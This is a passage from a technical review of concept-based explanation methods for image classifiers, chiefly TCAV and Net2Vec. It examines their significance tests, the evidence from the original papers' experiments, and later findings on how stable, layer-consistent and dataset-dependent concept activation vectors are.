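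Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. They divide by two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. Li instead divides by the number of concepts. The choice of divisor matters when an analyst runs many tests. Trying 20 concepts in each of 10 layers takes 200 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 about five would come out significant even if no concept had any effect.

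A more serious gap is that every run uses the same concept pictures. Anything else those pictures share, such as grass, affects all 500 CAVs alike, so it can make their scores agree. Repeating the runs tests whether the result depends on the choice of random pictures, but not whether the concept pictures represent stripes.

TCAV's significance test can therefore pass a concept set with no concept in it. Suppose the "concept" is one fixed batch of random photographs, the rest of the network is linear, and the CAV is the difference of means. In each run, the score is 1 if the fixed batch has a higher average logit for the class than the fresh random batch, and 0 if it has a lower one. Over many runs, the average score is the share of random batches with a lower average logit than the fixed batch. For batches of equal size, this share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,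 so with 500 runs the test would nearly always find a significant difference from 0.5. Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs doesn't help if the test still compares only averages. A stricter check would use many different random batches in place of the concept, run the whole procedure for each, and count how often their average scores were as extreme as the one for "striped".

### Relative CAVs

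Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose pictures differ mainly in colour. When an analyst contrasts each with random photographs, both CAVs point largely towards "hair". To make a relative CAV, the analyst instead trains the classifier to separate one concept from the other, so whatever they share largely cancels out.

Suppose that, in the worked example, pictures of dotted things have average activations of (4, 1). Subtracting the random pictures' average of (1, −1) gives (3, 2), and so a CAV of about (0.83, 0.55). This is close to the "striped" CAV, with a cosine of 0.94, and its sensitivities are positive for the same four zebras, so "striped" and "dotted" both score 0.8. The relative CAV is the difference between the "striped" average of (4, 3) and the "dotted" average of (4, 1), scaled to length 1, which gives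 (0, 1). Its sensitivities are the second numbers in the gradients, 0, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Three are positive, so the relative score for "striped" against "dotted" is 0.6.

With more than two concepts, the analyst can contrast each one with a pool of all the others, such as stripes with dotted and meshed textures. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, so their published scores often depend on the alternatives they chose. A high score for "striped" relative to "dotted" means that moving from dots towards stripes raises the zebra logit. Stripes may count in favour of "zebra", dots may count against it, or both. The score can also be high when the difference barely affects the logit, because it still counts only the sign of the effect.

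### From a high score to reliance on a concept

A high score literally means that a small step along this vector at this layer raises the logit for most pictures of this class. Li's chapter gives a score of 0.8 a stronger interpretation, saying that the concept positively influences 80 per cent of the predictions for the class. Getting from the literal meaning to the claim that the network relies on stripes to recognise zebras requires several more assumptions.

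One is that the vector represents stripes and little else. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes, then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape but not on colour. "Red" still had a high score. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common in training, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the first network probably did not use redness and that the "red" CAV partly represented "triangle". They point out that the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among its test pictures, but this is not decisive, because every red shape in these pictures is a triangle and a network could use red as evidence for a triangle without making mistakes.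 A TCAV score cannot show whether the network used redness or the "red" CAV partly represented "triangle".

TCAV also assumes that the small step predicts what happens when stripes appear or disappear. The derivative describes how the logit behaves close to a picture's activations, but removing a zebra's stripes is a large change, over which the logit may not change linearly. De Santis and colleagues point out a related problem, that gradients can saturate. Once a network has ample evidence for a class, more evidence hardly moves the logit. The sensitivity to stripes may then be close to zero, with a sign that depends on small errors, even though the logit would fall sharply if the stripes were removed. So a score near 0.5 is not good evidence that the network ignores a concept.

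The concept must also be present in the pictures if the claim is about how the network classified them, but the formula does not test for this. It gives a sensitivity to "striped" for a plain brown horse as well as for a zebra, and a positive value for the horse cannot mean that stripes helped the network to recognise it. *Cause and Effect* (2021) reports an extreme case, in which an AlexNet was trained on captioned pictures and no picture of a dog had the caption "cat". In the network's fifth layer, the sensitivity of the class "dog" to the caption "cat" was still positive for every picture in the sample, which corresponds to a TCAV score of 1. The paper concludes that such derivatives are not a reliable explanation. A tiny step in the "cat" direction might really raise the dog logit, but the caption "cat" was never a sign of a dog in the training data.

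Finally, each score describes only one layer, and a concept's score can differ between layers. Using the same artificial pictures, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in another. The classifiers recognised crosses with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, so poor CAVs are not an obvious explanation. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for people with little or no expertise in machine learning. Such people can choose the example pictures, but it takes expertise to decide which layer's score to rely on and to know that a perfect score at the last layer may mean very little.

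## What the original papers tested, and on whom

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV mostly on cases where they already had an idea of the right answer. They first checked whether a CAV, a vector trained on pictures of a concept, picks out the same concept in other pictures.

### Sorted pictures and familiar associations

For this check, they ranked pictures by how closely their activations align with a CAV and printed the top three and bottom three. They ranked doctors, bosses and chief executives by "lab coat", and corgis and salmon by "porous". A reader can see whether the top three doctors are wearing lab coats, but it is not obvious which corgi should count as the most porous. They also used DeepDream, which alters an image step by step to strengthen a chosen response, to draw the patterns a CAV responds to. Neither check produces a number, and the printed pictures come only from the two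 ends of the ranking, so a reader can't tell whether the middle is in a sensible order. Fong and Vedaldi object to showing only a filter's strongest images for much the same reason.

On held-out pictures, the linear classifiers behind the CAVs were accurate for colours in every layer, while those for people and objects improved in later layers. This fits what Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet, where colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers and more object and part detectors appear in the last convolutional layer. Kim and colleagues use the accuracy as a rough guide to the layer in which a network learns a concept. That is doubtful for colours, since Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet.

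The paper then reports TCAV scores for ordinary ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet and in Inception V3, a later network. "Red" scored high for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts. Other scores suggested social bias. "Female" scored high for the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to the race of the people in the concept pictures.

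The dumbbell and ping-pong results are better evidence than the zebras, because other researchers had already found the same associations by different means. A 2015 DeepDream picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it, and Stock and Cisse had linked ping-pong balls to race in 2017. For the other results, Kim and colleagues took scores that matched common sense as confirmation of the method and uncomfortable ones, such as the apron score, as discoveries about the network. A wrong score would therefore be hard to recognise. To check the apron result, somebody would have to compare the network's answers on pictures of men and women in similar aprons.

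### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

The paper's controlled experiment is stronger because the researchers knew what information the networks could learn from. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word on each. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 30 per cent, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. At 100 per cent, the captions were useless for identifying the class. The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level, which could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both.

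The TCAV paper tested whether each network relied on the object or the caption by running it on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant that the network could classify the pictures from the object alone, and a drop meant that it had depended on the caption. The paper then compared these accuracies with the TCAV scores for two kinds of CAV, one trained on the pictures of each class and the other on the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled.

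For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image was also high. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption. Accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the score for the image. This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores reflect what a network uses. The formula does not guarantee this result. The score counts only signs, so the concept a network relies on more would not necessarily get the higher score.

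Still, the test is small and fairly easy. Kim and colleagues report the comparison for two classes in four networks, and they judged the match by looking at charts, without measuring agreement. The "image" concept for cabs was pictures of cabs, so the concept and the class were nearly the same thing. An analyst who asks about stripes and zebras has a harder problem, because the CAV has to isolate one property from everything else in the pictures.

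The accuracies are also only an approximate ground truth, as the researchers acknowledge. A network that can identify a cab from either the object or the caption will stay accurate when the captions are removed, even if it mostly relies on the caption when both are present. Pictures with deliberately wrong captions would show which one it relies on more. If the network classifies a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber, it is relying more on the caption.

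The agreement for cabs and cucumbers does not hold for every network trained on captioned pictures. *Cause and Effect*, for example, reports a misleading result for dogs and the caption "cat".

### Fifty people looking at saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the same networks for their only experiment with a group of people. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them saliency maps for the networks trained with 0 and 100 per cent noise. They made the maps with integrated gradients, which adds up the pixel derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image.

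Each worker evaluated only one of the two networks and did six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their saliency maps, then separately rated how important the image and the caption were to the network on a ten-point scale. Workers also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They did not have to choose directly between image and caption. The researchers compared the two importance ratings with the approximate ground truth from the accuracy tests.

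The maps conveyed the more important concept correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Fifty workers doing six tasks each makes 300 judgements. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, but judgements by the same worker are not independent, so the real margin is wider. The result is therefore consistent with either guessing or a small benefit. The chance level is also slightly uncertain, because two random ratings on a ten-point scale tie one time in ten and the chance level depends on how one counts ties.

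Results also varied around the average across the twelve conditions (two networks, three classes and two map types). In more than half of them, the workers either saw no significant difference between image and caption or rated the wrong one higher. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type failed to do so for the same network and class. So the workers were not guessing throughout. For cabs in the network trained without noise, they rated the caption as more important, although the network depended more on the image.

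Workers were also about as likely to be highly confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is the most worrying result for anyone who uses saliency maps in practice, because a user who is sure of a wrong answer probably won't look further, as an unsure user might.

None of the 50 workers saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compare the workers' answers with the TCAV results and point out that TCAV correctly ranked the image first for cabs. But the workers had to interpret the saliency maps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves. The experiment is evidence that two kinds of saliency map inform untrained people poorly, but it did not test how well such people understand TCAV.

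The researchers could have made the comparison fair in two ways. They could have left people out and computed how much of each map's brightness falls on the caption, which would test both methods on faithfulness alone. Or they could have shown TCAV scores to a second group of workers and asked them the same questions. That group would probably have done well, but only because a chart with one bar for "image" and one for "caption" nearly gives the answer. The researchers had already chosen the two concepts that mattered, whereas a user with an unfamiliar network has to think of them first.

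*CX-ToM* (2021), a paper on explanations meant to increase trust in image recognition, states that TCAV "is expected to achieve higher human trust and reliance values" than attention-based explanations because it uses high-level concepts. The 2018 TCAV paper cannot support this prediction. Higher trust would not necessarily be an improvement either, since the workers shown saliency maps were often confident and wrong.

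### One doctor and a model of eye disease

The paper's test closest to real use involved a model for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The model grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the same grade on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested whether these signs mattered to the model and discussed the results with one medical expert.

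For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the scores partly disagreed with medical practice, because HMA, a category of aneurysms that doctors associate with grade 2, had a fairly high score. The model also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Given this, the doctor said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA for grade 1, and the researchers concluded that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a model's errors.

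The suggestion is reasonable, but the score supports it less than it seems to. A high score for HMA at grade 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which by itself favours the correct grade. HMA would explain the mistakes only if the same step raised the logit for grade 2 by more, and the score cannot show that because it only counts signs for one class. To test whether HMA causes the mistakes, one could check whether the difference between the two logits is more sensitive to HMA in the grade 1 photographs the model got wrong than in those it got right.

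No one followed the doctor's advice either. TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to a concept but can't reduce it, so the team would have had to retrain or edit the model and then count the errors again. Outsiders would find it hard to continue the work because, as Schwalbe notes in her survey of datasets, the concept data are not freely available. One expert found the output meaningful enough to suggest a change. That is encouraging for a new method, but it is anecdotal evidence of usefulness and doesn't show that the doctor did any task better or faster than before.

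An appendix suggests that TCAV might also help detect images altered to fool a network. Kim and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a noise image and a picture of something other than a zebra so that GoogLeNet classified both as "zebra" with at least 99 per cent confidence. The pattern of TCAV scores for these adversarial examples differed from the pattern for real zebras, so an unusual pattern might serve as a warning. The researchers say this may not be enough to build a defence, and they did not measure how many attacks it would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

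### Net2Vec had no participants

Fong and Vedaldi tested Net2Vec by computation only, using set IoU to measure outlining and accuracy to measure classification. They also compared the learned weights with the scores of single filters. In AlexNet's fifth layer, filters that outlined a concept better on their own tended to get larger positive weights in the combination, and the correlation was statistically significant for about 82 per cent of the concepts. The result shows that the weights are not arbitrary, but this test again compares two sets of numbers from the same network.

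Paid raters checked the labels from Network Dissection, Net2Vec's predecessor. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of that work, adds that the raters did not know whether a label came from a person or from the method. Fong and Vedaldi mention that such earlier studies used human judgements, but they did not repeat the check for combinations of filters.

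### Marbot's comparison of five methods

The question of technical ability and user value comes from a bachelor's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Investigation of the evaluation techniques and tools used for model-specific XAI models* (Marbot, 2022). ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence, and "model-specific" methods work only with a particular kind of model.) Marbot compared how the inventors of five explanation methods had evaluated them. He sorted the tests in their papers into the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, and ran no experiments of his own.

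Besides TCAV, Net2Vec and ACE, Marbot included SIDU, which marks the regions of an image responsible for a prediction, and a method by Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid from *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021). That method uses inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples, to describe how a network tells a normal face from one with its eyes, nose or mouth in the wrong place. The table gives Marbot's classification of the tests.

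| Method | Functionally grounded | Human-grounded | Application-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Fidelity | Simulatability | None |
| SIDU | Fidelity, robustness | Simulatability | Judgement of medical experts |
| ACE | Importance of concepts | Coherence, meaningfulness | None |
| Net2Vec | Fidelity, by IoU | None | None |
| Concept analysis with ILP | Fidelity, by IoU and agreement with the network | None | None |

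"Fidelity" here means faithfulness, and Marbot counts ACE's test of importance as a form of it, so by his count all five papers tested it. He observes that the papers seem to assume people will understand the explanations. His clearest example is Net2Vec, which he calls "more of a demonstration of a technical ability than a quality of explanation" that relates to a user. He allows that its arithmetic with concepts could support comprehension or trust, but adds that nobody had tested this rigorously on people.

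Marbot is plainly right that Net2Vec had no participants, but his table is less reliable about what the methods achieved. He defines fidelity as agreement between an explanation and what the model actually does, but IoU measures what a layer encodes, whether or not the classifier uses it. By that definition, Net2Vec did not really pass a test of fidelity. The ILP method has a better claim to have passed one, because its inventors also checked whether the rules gave the same answers as the network.

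The entry for TCAV under human-grounded tests is a more serious mistake. It refers to the experiment with 50 workers, who saw saliency maps, not TCAV. They also rated the importance of two concepts rather than predicting the network's output, which is what the dissertation means by simulatability. Without that entry, the last two columns are the same for TCAV and Net2Vec, except for the conversation with the doctor.

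SIDU, the only method with an entry at every level, has a similar problem. In its human-grounded test, as Marbot describes it, researchers recorded where people looked while identifying an object and compared this with SIDU's heat map. Agreement would show that the map resembles human attention, but a network can reach the right answer using other parts of the image. In the application-grounded test, eye specialists judged explanations as good or bad without knowing which method had produced them, but they did not have to use the explanations. So the dissertation, read strictly, supports a broader complaint than the one about Net2Vec, because none of the five papers appears to have measured whether an explanation made anyone better at a real task.

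Five papers cannot represent a whole field, and Marbot acknowledges that his comparison is partly subjective. He also cites the SIDU paper on how expensive it is to run tests with people. His sentence about Net2Vec is best read as a sensible question from a student who had read the paper closely, and the answer depends on what each method was claimed to do.

### What the two methods promised

Fong and Vedaldi promised an account of what a network's layers represent. They open by saying that researchers understand deep networks poorly, so improvements may come only from intuition and trial and error. It is fair to say that their paper demonstrates a technical ability, and this is hardly a criticism. IoU and accuracy are suitable evidence for its findings about filters and concepts, within the limits of a linear method, and a user study would add nothing to that evidence.

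In places, Net2Vec calls its approach "interpretable" and describes the masks from combinations of filters as informative even for most of the weaker examples. Whether a mask is informative depends on who is looking at it, and the paper reports only the two researchers' own judgement. Marbot's objection has some force here. A modest study would have been enough to meet it, for instance one in which raters named the object in masks from both methods without knowing which method had produced each mask.

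TCAV's designers wanted it to suit people with little or no expertise in machine learning, and they present its "human-friendly" concepts as an advantage over pixels. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call TCAV a potentially useful technique "in an analyst's toolbox". In the published tests, no one without such expertise collected the example pictures, chose a layer or interpreted the scores. The doctor became involved after the researchers had done the analysis. The paper therefore shows that TCAV can answer questions phrased in everyday concepts, but not whether the people who think in those concepts can use it.

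For this reason, the criticism that these methods work technically but don't help users applies more strongly to TCAV than to Net2Vec, even though TCAV has better evidence that its explanations reflect what a network uses. Been Kim, TCAV's first author, had also co-written the 2017 paper that asked researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. By that standard, the caption experiment supports a claim about four small networks. To support a claim about accessibility, an experiment would need to have people like the 50 workers choose their own concepts, run TCAV on a network trained on captioned images and work out that it relied on the captions.

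## How stable and specific concept vectors are

An analyst who uses TCAV assumes that a different set of pictures would give nearly the same CAV, and that a CAV labelled "striped" represents stripes. Researchers have checked both assumptions without human participants, using proofs and networks whose training data they controlled. The results support the first assumption more strongly than the second.

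### How quickly a CAV settles

The CAV changes slightly from run to run because each run uses new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variability by adding up the variances of all the vector's components. They proved that, for logistic regression with a fixed set of concept pictures, this total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many cuts it to a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random pictures surround the average concept picture in activation space and that the CAV approaches a fixed vector as N grows.

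The variance of the difference of means falls as 1/N because the average of N independent pictures has a variance proportional to 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau derived similar results for support vector machines. They then tested networks for photographs, income data, film reviews and combinations of images and text. They trained 50 CAVs for each value of N they tested, between 10 and 300, and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all settings.

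The limit that the CAV approaches still depends on the concept pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the covariance of the difference of means when both sets vary:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the number of random pictures and the covariance of their activations, and $n_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the same for the concept pictures. Suppose the activations for each kind of picture have a total variance of 1 and the analyst has 50 concept pictures, which is about average for a concept in BRODEN. With 50 random pictures, the variance of the CAV is 0.04. With 500 it is 0.022, and with 5,000 it is 0.0202. Beyond a few hundred random pictures, reducing the variance much further requires more concept pictures, which somebody has to label.

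TCAV's usual significance test misses this source of variation because it keeps the same concept pictures in every run. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for networks that detect skin cancer, which draws new concept pictures as well as new random ones in each of 20 runs. However, the 60 or 100 concept pictures for each run come from a pool of only 142 to 452, so the sets overlap. Drawing new sets also can't reveal a flaw that the whole pool shares.

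### Why the score can keep varying

In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the CAV became more stable. They attribute this largely to borderline pictures, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of that sensitivity and so change whether the picture counts toward the score.

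A simple model from *α-TCAV*, by Schnoor and colleagues, makes the effect easy to calculate. It treats a picture's estimated sensitivity as its true sensitivity plus a normally distributed error that shrinks as the number of examples, $N$, grows. If the error has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the chance that the picture counts as positive is as follows.

| True sensitivity | N = 25 | N = 400 | N = 2,500 |
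|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error shrinks from 0.2 in the first column to 0.02 in the last. This makes no difference for the picture in the bottom row, because an error centred on zero is positive half the time whatever its size. That picture's vote therefore has a variance of 1/4 at every N, the maximum for a number between 0 and 1.

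Every picture in a run uses the same CAV, so the sensitivities of borderline pictures with similar gradients change sign together, which makes the score vary more between runs. Suppose that, out of 100 zebra pictures, 60 have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 20 are borderline with similar gradients. The score is then either 0.6 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the borderline pictures changed sign independently, the standard deviation would be only about 0.02.

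Few real pictures have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so in theory nearly every vote settles with enough examples. Getting the sign right 98 per cent of the time for a true sensitivity of 0.01 would take about 40,000 examples. In experiments with at most 300 random pictures per run, a very slow decline would look much like a constant, and the consequence for an analyst with an ordinary budget is the same either way.

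The effect is greatest when the rest of the network is linear, because all the pictures then share one gradient and the score can only be 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues report such a case for the concept "necktie" in the last convolutional stage of their Inception network for hair colour. Over 30 runs, CAVs from a support vector machine gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce. An analyst who ran the test once would have concluded either that neckties always counted towards the class or that they never did, depending on the random pictures.

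### Dividing a fixed number of pictures

To get a stable vector, for example to correct a model, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend putting all the random pictures into one run and using the difference of means. In their tests on income data, this method gave the least variable CAVs for a given computing time. To get a stable score, they recommend splitting the pictures among several runs, such as 2,000 pictures into 20 runs of 100, and averaging the results, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

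Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice about scores. Splitting the pictures makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. With 400 pictures in a single run, the picture in the top row of the table counts as positive 98 per cent of the time. With 16 runs of 25 pictures, it has only a 69 per cent chance of counting as positive in each run, so the average over the runs is about 0.69. This average varies less between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.15), but it is much further from the correct answer of 1.

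Splitting works much better for a truly neutral picture, where a single run gives either 0 or 1 but the average of 16 runs is usually near 0.5. The advice in both papers can therefore be right, because averaging protects well against a confident conclusion about a concept that has no effect, but understates how consistently a weak concept acts.

Schnoor and colleagues propose training one CAV on all the examples instead and using their smooth version of the score. If their model of the errors holds, a suitable steepness for the curve gives the same expected result as the multi-run method, with about a third less variance. They tested this on ten attributes and ten species in a bird photo dataset, redrawing the examples 250 times for each setting. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence the scores indicate.

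The bird experiment also revealed a problem that averaging cannot solve. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV trained on all the birds with and without it may partly represent the species. To address this, Schnoor and colleagues built a second, species-balanced reference vector from comparisons within each species. The two references could give considerably different scores. For some of the smoothed methods, the error relative to the species-balanced reference grew slightly with more examples, because there was less noise to mask the systematic difference.

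### What the concept is compared with

Several newer ways of computing a CAV are closely related. The pattern-based CAV, which *Navigating Neural Space* introduced, is the direction that best tracks the strength of the concept, instead of the one that best separates two sets of pictures. With yes-or-no labels, it equals the average of the concept pictures minus the average of the random ones. The fast CAV is the average of the concept pictures minus the average of all the pictures, concept and random. Schnoor and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that these two vectors always point the same way, and that the fast one is exactly half as long when the two sets of pictures are the same size.

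In the earlier worked example, the striped pictures had average activations of (4, 3) and the random pictures (1, −1), so the pattern-based CAV is (3, 4). Subtracting the average of all the pictures, (2.5, 1), from (4, 3) gives (1.5, 2), which is half as long but points in the same direction. TCAV counts only signs, so both vectors give the same score. Ridge regression, another common linear method, approaches this direction when its penalty on large weights is strong. Agreement among these methods is therefore not independent evidence that a CAV is right.

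A pattern-based CAV differs from one trained to separate the sets. Suppose activation 1 responds to stripes and brightness, while activation 2 responds only to brightness. A classifier can isolate stripes by subtracting activation 2 from activation 1, so its vector points along (1, −1). A step in that direction lowers activation 2, even though stripes don't affect it. If the striped and random pictures are equally bright on average, the difference of means is (1, 0), which better describes how stripes change the activations. But if the striped pictures are brighter, the difference of means also includes the extra brightness.

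Aslam and colleagues compared support vector machines with pattern-based CAVs on four image datasets and one text dataset. On pictures of skin lesions, the average standard deviation of the score was lower with the pattern-based CAV, falling from 0.27 to 0.11 in ResNet and from 0.31 to 0.23 in DenseNet. On artificial pictures of shapes, the standard deviation barely changed in two of the three networks. A support vector machine depends mainly on the few pictures closest to its boundary, which can change with every random batch, whereas an average uses all the pictures equally.

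They had less evidence that the steadier vectors were also correct. In the portraits they used, 99.35 per cent of the blond people wore no necktie, so they expected "necktie" to count towards the class "not blond". They found this with both methods at the pooling layer and concluded that the pattern-based CAV captures the right direction. But the portraits only make it plausible that a network would use neckties to classify hair colour. A CAV that represented men in formal clothes might have passed the same check.

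Whichever method the analyst chooses, the result depends on the pictures that stand for "not the concept". If the random pictures in the worked example had average activations of (1, 3) instead of (1, −1), the CAV for the same striped pictures would be (3, 0), and the zebra score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The choice of these pictures is fairly arbitrary, and Schnoor and colleagues show that someone can manipulate the scores to get a particular result.

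Nicolson and colleagues faced this choice when they tested a melanoma classifier. The classifiers behind the CAVs for clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the comparison pictures were random images of skin. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent with pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. For irrelevant features, such as a ruler or dark corners, accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent. Changing the comparison also changed the concept. A CAV that contrasts irregular streaks with no streaks may mainly represent streaks, regular or not.

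### One concept in several layers

The CAVs for one concept in two layers are separate vectors in different spaces, and analysts often treat them as two measurements of the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues define what that would require. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of the earlier layer into those of the later one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

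$$f(a_1+v_1)=f(a_1)+v_2$$

They prove that adding the concept in the earlier layer can have the same effect as adding it in the later one only if $f$ consists of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly after each step of $v_1$. A real network is very unlikely to have that form.

They also measured the mismatch for "striped" in the late layers of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The two CAVs matched better than random vectors did. But some mismatch remained even when the researchers adjusted the second vector to reduce it. They suggest that different layers represent different components of a concept.

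In the same network, tests in a late layer showed that "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while tests in earlier layers showed no sign that the classes were sensitive to it. The classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy in every layer. An analyst who tested only one layer could have reached either conclusion, depending on the layer.

To find out how often layers disagree about a concept, the researchers counted the layers in which it scored above the average for random CAVs. Their measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For six classes and 16 concepts on ImageNet, the mean was 0.868, and 14 per cent of the values were 0.5 or lower, compared with 23 per cent on their artificial pictures. The layers split evenly in only 2.1 per cent of cases on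 ImageNet and 5.5 per cent on the artificial pictures.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers. This shows where the layers give conflicting results but not which result to trust, and each result may be accurate for a different aspect of the concept.

Aslam and colleagues propose a shortcut called E-TCAV for analysts interested only in the last five layers of a network. They compute a pattern-based CAV at the layer just before the final weighted sum and use its score for the other layers too. This cut computing time by 13 to 32 per cent in their tests. To justify the shortcut, they measured agreement between two layers as one minus the average difference between their scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75.

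That is a modest standard, since an agreement of 0.75 allows an average difference of 0.25, enough to separate a clear influence from none. Some of the best results also follow from arithmetic. In ResNet and Inception, the chosen layer averages each map of the layer before it over all positions. Subtracting two averages gives the same result as averaging the differences, so the two layers must give the same score when the pictures are the same. Agreement was uneven in earlier layers. On ImageNet, pattern-based CAVs agreed less than those from a support vector machine in several layers (0.66 against 0.93 in one layer of ResNet), and Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine there.

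### Related concepts and positions in the image

Nicolson and colleagues use the term entanglement for cases such as the "red" CAV that partly represented "triangle". They studied this using three sets of artificial pictures. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two CAVs had a small positive similarity. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

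Entanglement also occurs between concepts that exclude each other. The CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green". A class could then get a high score for "red" because blue makes the network less likely to predict that class.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the CAVs of related concepts relate to each other as expected. For example, the CAVs for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should not point in the same direction. An analyst can use this check to spot a questionable CAV, but not to correct it. If two properties always occur together in the available pictures, no calculation on those pictures can separate their effects. The analyst would have to find or make pictures that show one property without the other.

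A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. TCAV keeps the activations from each image position separate, so the vector can give weight to some positions and ignore others. When researchers greyed out parts of striped pictures, leaving stripes only at the edges or only in the middle, the CAVs had almost no weight outside the striped areas. An analyst whose examples all have stripes in the centre is therefore testing for stripes in the centre, rather than stripes anywhere in the image.

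A CAV that depends on a concept's position in the image can be useful when this is deliberate. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of the image. CAVs for stripes on the left scored high for this class, while the scores for stripes on the right were often no different from those of random CAVs. The network's response to stripes thus depended on their position, as it should have.

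To detect unintended dependence on position, they arrange the CAV's components by location and map the vector's length at each one. This works for convolutional networks but not for transformers, where they found preliminary signs of the same dependence. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses a blunter remedy, averaging the activations over all positions before training the CAV. This stops the CAV from favouring a position, but it also prevents the CAV from revealing whether the network favours one.

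### Different probe datasets, different explanations

CAVs for the same concept can be unrelated when they are learned from different datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene twice, using labelled pictures from ADE20k and then from Pascal, two of the collections that make up BRODEN. For 32 concepts common enough to learn from both, the average cosine between the two CAVs was below 0.1, where unrelated directions would average zero. The cosine was 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock".

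Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how often each CAV ranked a picture with the concept above one without it. The averages were 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal, so poor training does not explain the mismatch. In a layer with many activations, several nearly unrelated directions can separate the same pictures well. However, the comparison covers only the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Even if two vectors are very different, their dot products with a gradient may still have the same sign.

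The collection also affected other kinds of explanation. Of 123 filters that the researchers labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the network's answer from the concepts in a picture. For ice-hockey arenas, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The researchers suspect that the mix of pictures caused these differences. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k.

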